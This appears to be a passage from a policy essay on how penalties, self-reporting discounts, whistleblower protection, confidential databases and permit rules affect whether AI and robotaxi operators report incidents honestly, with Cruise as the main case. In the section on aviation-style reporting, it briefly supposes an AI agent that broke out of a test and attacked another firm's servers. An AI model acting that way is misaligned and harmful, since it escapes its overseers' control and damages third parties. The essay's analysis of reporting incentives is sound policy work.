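Random rechecks and outside records make it easier to catch an operator that shades its data. An operator may still try if a truthful report could lead to a recall, a lawsuit or a suspended permit. Regulators can respond by increasing the penalties for failing to report problems or by protecting operators from some of the consequences of reporting them honestly.

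### When silence is cheaper

Suppose an honest report costs the operator an amount C. If it stays silent, there is a probability p that someone finds out, and the operator then pays C anyway plus a penalty F. Silence therefore costs p × (C + F) on average, which is less than C when:

F < C × (1 − p) ÷ p

Suppose reporting a fault would cost an operator $10 million in repairs and lost business. If a regulator has a 50% chance of discovering a hidden fault, the penalty, on top of those costs, must exceed $10 million for reporting to be cheaper on average. If the chance is 10%, the penalty must exceed $90 million. Raising the chance of detection from 10% to 50% therefore cuts the required penalty to one-ninth.

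The formula can show only whether a penalty is roughly the right size. Managers may misjudge the odds, care more about their own jobs than the company's money, or tell the truth regardless of the consequences. A hidden fault can also hurt more people, which increases what the company eventually has to pay.

### Cruise's fines and its larger losses

Cruise paid three penalties for not telling regulators that its robotaxi had dragged a pedestrian. The table shows how much an honest report could have cost the company before staying silent had the lower expected cost.

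| Penalty | Amount | Break-even cost of honesty, p = 0.5 | Break-even cost of honesty, p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 | $112,500 | $12,500 |
| Criminal fine | $500,000 | $500,000 | $56,000 |
| NHTSA | $1.5 million | $1.5 million | $167,000 |
| All three | $2.1 million | $2.1 million | $235,000 |
| NHTSA's maximum for a related series of violations | $139 million | $139 million | $15.5 million |

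A company that expects an honest report to lead to a recall and a pause in service could easily estimate that the report would cost it more than the three fines, which totalled $2.1 million. General Motors reported an adjusted loss of $2.7 billion at Cruise for 2023, or about $7.4 million a day, so the fines equalled about seven hours of losses.

Cruise offered to pay California $75,000. In a ruling, the California Public Utilities Commission asked why the company should not pay $112,500, or another amount under two other sections of state law. Cruise finally paid $112,500, which Claims Journal reports was the maximum allowed. The commission also rejected calls for an independent investigation, according to SFist (2024).

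NHTSA's maximum penalty of $139 million sounds much more severe, but daily penalties add up slowly. At the daily limit of $27,874 that NHTSA quoted to Tesla, a single violation would take almost 14 years to reach the maximum. Cruise left two reports uncorrected until November 3, 2023. At the 2025 rate, the most NHTSA could charge for those two reports is about $1.5 million, close to what Cruise paid. An operator that hides a death for a week risks less than $200,000 for that one report. The maximum matters more when there are many violations. NHTSA listed more than 120 late reports for Tesla, and if it proved that all of them broke the rules, the penalties could reach the maximum in about six weeks.

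Cruise lost far more when California suspended its driverless permits. Bensinger (2024), in *Exclusive-GM's Cruise valuation slashed by more than half, adding to woes*, reports that an outside valuation of Cruise's shares fell from $24.27 to $11.80 in one quarter. General Motors cut about $1 billion from Cruise's annual budget, and Cruise cut a quarter of its jobs. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business.

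The sentence missing from a crash report explains only part of these losses. General Motors blamed growing competition and the cost of expanding when it closed the business, according to Fortune (2024). A car driven by Cruise's software had also dragged a woman along a street, and California might have suspended the permits even if the company had disclosed that at once. Cruise paid her $8 million, most of which it would probably have owed after an honest report too. In the formula, these losses belong in C, and only the extra loss caused by concealment counts as F.

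How the penalty is split between the problem and its concealment matters more than the total. Suppose a company that hides a problem loses $1 billion if it is discovered. If $750 million of that is for the concealment, reporting the problem would cost $250 million, so staying silent is cheaper on average only when the chance of discovery is below 25%. If $250 million is for the concealment, silence is cheaper whenever the chance is below 75%. A regulator that suspends operators for the same length of time whether or not they report a problem gives them little reason to report it, however expensive the suspension is.

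Leaving the dragging out of its report was a bad risk for Cruise, even with small fines. It had already sent NHTSA the full video and played it to city officials, so discovery was almost certain. Bigger fines might not have changed the report, because the paralegal who drafted it said he did not know about the dragging, but they might have persuaded Cruise to have someone who knew the facts check it.

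### Why lighter treatment can work better than heavier fines

Economists have studied this problem in pollution and safety regulation. In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, Kaplow and Shavell (1994) worked out how a regulator should treat people who report their own violations. Suppose the regulator fines violators $10 million and catches one in ten, so a violator pays $1 million on average. If it charges $900,000 to anyone who confesses, confessing is cheaper than staying silent. The expected penalty falls by only 10%, so companies have almost as much reason as before to avoid violations.

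Kaplow and Shavell identify two gains from self-reporting. The regulator saves money because it doesn't have to detect people who report themselves, and those people face a certain penalty instead of an uncertain one. With AI systems, self-reporting has a third gain because the regulator learns about a fault while other cars or hospitals are still running the same software.

The table uses the earlier example of a fault that costs $10 million to report. It shows how large the penalty for silence must be if the regulator reduces that cost only for operators that come forward.

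| Cost of an honest report | Penalty needed, p = 0.5 | Penalty needed, p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $10 million | $90 million |
| $7 million | $4 million | $60 million |
| $4 million | None | $30 million |
| $1 million | None | None |

When the chance of detection is one in ten, taking $1 million off the cost of reporting does as much to encourage honest reporting as adding $10 million to the penalty. Lowering the cost of reporting also avoids two problems with huge fines. A start-up can't pay more than it owns, and a company that faces ruin if caught has a strong reason to destroy the evidence.

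Even if a regulator waives its fine and shortens a suspension for a company that reports honestly, it can't stop customers from leaving or victims from suing. Waiving all of Cruise's fines would have saved the company $2.1 million of a much larger loss. Discounts also do little when detection is very unlikely. If the chance of detection is one in 100, hiding the $10 million fault costs a company $100,000 on average before any penalty, so reporting it must cost almost nothing to be the better choice. But if reporting costs that little, companies have less reason to prevent incidents.

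A lower penalty for self-reporting has no effect on an operator that never looks for faults, since it has nothing to report. It also loses its purpose if the operator can wait until an investigation starts and still receive it. The Justice Department gave Cruise credit for publishing its internal investigation, offering witnesses and parting with the employees responsible, but Cruise had contacted prosecutors only after hearing that they were investigating. Such credit rewards cooperation, which helps prosecutors but does little to bring hidden incidents to light.

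The U.S. Department of Justice rewards companies that come forward first. In a foreign bribery case against Balt, a medical device company, it announced the first settlement under a department-wide policy that credits self-reporting. The department said the case demonstrated the value of coming forward, but one settlement doesn't show whether the policy has led more companies to report themselves.

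### Criminal offences in the UK

Britain has chosen heavier punishment, with some protection for honest answers. Under section 24 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a company responsible for self-driving vehicles commits an offence if it gives the government false or misleading information relevant to their safety, or fails to provide required safety information. Information is relevant if it would affect "a reasonable observer's assessment" of how safely the vehicle is likely to travel. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, an unlimited fine in the higher courts, or both.

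Prosecutors don't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone. The company can defend itself by proving that it took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence, but this defence isn't available to anyone who destroys or alters information to keep it from the government. A law like this would have suited the Cruise case, where investigators spent months on what employees had intended. Cruise would have had to explain why three people approved a report that left out the dragging, which would obviously affect an observer's view of the car's safety.

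The Act also applies to individuals. A company may have to nominate someone responsible for its safety information, and if the company commits an offence, that person is also guilty unless they took all reasonable precautions. Senior managers are guilty if they consent to the offence or connive in it. The maximum sentence rises to 14 years if the missing information would have revealed a heightened risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident and such an incident then kills or seriously injures someone.

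Honest witnesses get some protection in return. When the government formally demands information or an interview, prosecutors generally can't use a person's answers against them in a criminal trial, unless the person is charged with lying or withholding safety information.

None of this has deterred anyone yet, because Section 24 did not take effect when the Act became law in May 2024. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026) explains that rules on permits for passenger services came into force in May 2026, but that much of the Act still depended on further regulations as of July. CMS, another law firm, expects full implementation, including the system for authorising self-driving vehicles, in the second half of 2027. Personal liability may also have a drawback, because a nominated executive who fears prison may send the regulator thousands of pages to make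 sure nothing is missing.

### Fines and whistleblowers under state AI laws

American state laws on advanced AI rely on civil fines. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. It bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models, and bans large developers from making such statements about how they follow their own safety frameworks. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. New York's RAISE Act, which also covers false statements, allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

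These fines are small for these companies. A large developer under either law has more than $500 million in annual revenue, so $1 million is less than a day's revenue. If the chance of discovery is one in ten, a $1 million fine outweighs the benefit of silence only when honesty would cost less than about $111,000. If a court agreed with the Midas Project that OpenAI had broken SB 53 three times, the company would pay at most $3 million, and bad publicity would probably hurt it more.

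A ban on false statements also misses much shading, which often consists of true statements that leave something out. A ban on misleading statements may cover some of these, but an exemption for good faith lets a company argue that it made the statement in good faith. The duty to report critical safety incidents is stronger against omissions, because a company can violate it by saying nothing.

Employees can make discovery more likely. SB 53 protects staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers may not punish them for telling the authorities about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, and large developers must also give them an anonymous way to report internally. Engineers who work on something else must rely on general employment law, which may not help if the incident was embarrassing but broke no rule. The wiki posts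 that OpenAI kept quiet about may have been such a case. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so employees in New York depend on the state's general law.

Protecting people who report works best when many people know of the hidden incident. Suppose each of them has a 2% chance of telling a regulator, whatever the others do. The chance that at least one speaks is about 10% if five people know and about 87% if 100 know. A company can therefore make discovery less likely by telling fewer people, but this also leaves fewer people able to fix the fault. Even 100 people may stay silent if they all assume that someone else has told the regulator. More than 100 people attended the Cruise meeting where staff discussed the car's movement after the crash, but the agencies learned of the dragging from videos and from one another.

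Rewards give employees another reason to report violations. US law lets NHTSA pay vehicle-industry whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the penalties it collects when these exceed $1 million. In 2021 it awarded more than $24 million to a former Hyundai employee. On Cruise's $1.5 million penalty, the reward would have been between $150,000 and $450,000. SB 53 offers no reward, and 30% of a $1 million fine would be little compensation for ending a career at a leading AI company. Rewards may tempt people to wait while a violation grows, or to go to the government with a problem that a manager would have fixed the same day.

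Bommasani and colleagues recommend protecting whistleblowers and creating safe harbours for outside evaluators. A safe harbour is a promise of legal protection to people who follow set rules. Evaluators who look for faults in a model may break its terms of use, and could then lose access or be sued. A safe harbour would reduce that risk, so more outsiders could check what the developer reports.

### Confidential reporting in aviation

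American aviation reduces the risk individuals take by reporting honestly. The Aviation Safety Reporting System takes confidential reports of unsafe events and hazards from pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and others. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, pays for the system but doesn't run it. According to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article by the pilots' association AOPA, the FAA asked NASA to take the reports because it recognised that its own enforcement role would discourage people from trusting the system.

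NASA staff screen each report, match it with others about the same event, and can call the person who sent it. They remove identifying details before the report enters a public database. In *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems*, NASA argues that such a system can often establish why something went wrong, which an official form may not reveal.

The FAA has promised not to use the reports for discipline. If it learns of a violation from another source, it will generally waive the penalty for someone who sent NASA a report within ten days and has had no violation in the previous five years. This protection doesn't cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations. A pilot who drifts to the wrong altitude therefore has a good reason to report it even if nobody else seems to have noticed, because the report will usually spare them a penalty if the FAA finds out.

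People use the system heavily. By September 2017, NASA had received more than 1.485 million reports and issued more than 6,350 alerts about hazards, or about one alert for every 230 reports. These figures don't show how many accidents the alerts prevented.

The number of reports is a poor guide to how safe flying is. NASA (2021) counted 107,879 reports in 2019 and 65,656 in 2020, a fall of 39%, because the pandemic had grounded flights. Air traffic controllers' share of reports rose from about 1% to about 10% after the FAA launched a new reporting programme for them, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. That increase does not show that controllers became more careless. When reports recovered to more than 100,000 in 2023, NASA called this a "positive indication of a healthy safety culture", as AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’* reports. That may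 be right, but more reports could also mean more flights or more mistakes. To calculate how often events occur, an analyst would need to know how much people flew and what share of events they reported.

Trout and colleagues want NIST, the US standards agency, to set up a voluntary, anonymised database of AI incidents, modelled on the aviation reporting system, alongside mandatory disclosure of severe incidents. Combining the two makes sense because the aviation system also leaves accidents to other investigators. NIST is a better host than a regulator that can fine the people who report.

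Copying the legal protection would be harder. A pilot mainly fears losing a licence, which the FAA can promise not to take away. AI engineers have no licence to lose, but they may fear being fired or sued for breaking a confidentiality agreement, so the law would have to protect them from their employers. Removing names may not be enough to hide the source of a report, because only a few companies could have trained an agent that broke out of a test and attacked another firm's servers, whereas thousands of pilots could have drifted to the wrong altitude. The database might have to delay such reports or describe them vaguely, which would make them less useful to other developers.

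### Legal privilege and evidence for victims

After a serious incident, a company's lawyers often take charge of the investigation. American courts generally let companies withhold confidential legal advice and documents prepared because of a likely lawsuit. If a lawyer hires the engineers who investigate a crash, the company can argue that it may withhold their findings too.

The argument doesn't always succeed. In 2020 a federal court ordered Capital One to give a report by the security firm Mandiant to customers who were suing over a data breach. The court found that the bank would have commissioned a similar report for business reasons anyway. A cautious lawyer could conclude that investigators should write less, or that fewer employees should see what they write. Either change would help the company defend a lawsuit, but would also make it harder to fix the fault.

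Companies therefore have a reasonable case for keeping internal reports out of court. An engineer who suspects that a known bug caused a death should be able to write that down right away, before anyone is sure, without expecting a lawyer to read it to a jury. Hospital staff may also discuss a missed sepsis alert more frankly if the discussion can't be used as evidence against them.

Victims have a strong case against a broad shield. If the law had let Tesla withhold the car's data in the Benavides case, the plaintiffs might never have learned what the car had detected. Lawsuits also expose incidents that regulators missed. A shield that reduces what operators lose by reporting honestly may therefore also reduce the chance of discovery. We can't use the formula to tell which effect is larger, because nobody has the necessary figures for AI companies.

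Two American laws protect analysis while leaving most of the facts available. Victims of a transport accident can't use the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about the cause as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, but they can use its investigators' factual findings. A hospital can keep its confidential safety analysis out of court if it prepares the analysis for an approved patient-safety organisation, but the patient's original medical record isn't protected. An AI incident law could likewise protect an engineer's analysis while leaving logs, video and software versions available to the court. Companies would still argue about where facts end and analysis begins, but a victim could hire another expert to analyse the evidence.

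Regulators can already limit how much a company withholds by claiming legal privilege. NHTSA told Tesla to list every document it withheld as privileged, including each document's date, subject, author and recipients, and the reason for withholding it. Such a list could show that an employee wrote about a crash months before the company reported it. Privilege doesn't cover the underlying facts, so a regulator can ask when the car stopped and whether it moved again, even if the company's only written account is in a letter to a lawyer.

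Prosecutors gave Cruise credit for sharing some privileged documents under a limited waiver. Other companies may hesitate to do the same, because many American courts hold that a document shown to the government also loses its privilege in private lawsuits. A law could remove that risk for documents given to a safety regulator. Lawyers will probably also resist giving forensic reports to insurers unless the law settles who else can read them.

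### Contracts and permits

A hospital manager who recommended an AI scribe will be embarrassed to report that it saved only half the promised time. The hospital can make that report easier to give by deciding before the trial what to measure and who will measure it. If it buys the scribe for 100 doctors, for example, it could start with 50 chosen at random and have its quality department compare the two groups' total time on notes, including corrections. The manager then can't pick the most flattering figures. The hospital could also let the manager's department keep the budget to try another tool if this one fails, so that the manager doesn't lose funding by reporting a bad result.

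The contract can state the result that justifies renewal, such as 30 minutes saved per doctor per day. Vendors may fairly object that poor training or slow computers at the hospital can spoil the result. An independent evaluator can record those problems, and the contract can allow a second trial after the hospital fixes them. Neither the vendor nor the manager should decide alone which doctors to leave out of the evaluation.

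Firms have a stronger incentive to hide incidents when their permits depend on a raw count. Suppose a city will suspend any robotaxi firm that reports ten crashes in a quarter, and a suspension would cost the firm $50 million. The firm has reported nine when one of its cars scrapes a parked van. If the chance of discovery is one in ten, the penalty for hiding the scrape, on top of the suspension, would have to exceed $450 million, more than three times NHTSA's maximum. The rule also penalizes a firm for driving more miles and for reporting minor crashes that a rival leaves out.

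The city could instead attach a small, predictable cost to each report, such as a $200,000 review. The penalty needed to deter firms from withholding reports would then fall to $1.8 million. The city could base permit decisions on crashes that are hard to hide, such as those in which an air bag deploys or someone goes to hospital, looking at their rate per mile and how the firm responded to each one. A single crash that reveals a dangerous fault could still justify an immediate suspension.

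A city can make honest crash reporting a condition of a firm's operating permit, separate from the firm's safety record. The city could check the firm's reports against police and insurance records every quarter and investigate any crash missing from them. A firm that reported 40 crashes and fixed their causes would keep operating, while one that reported ten and knowingly hid five others would lose its permit for longer than the crashes alone would justify.
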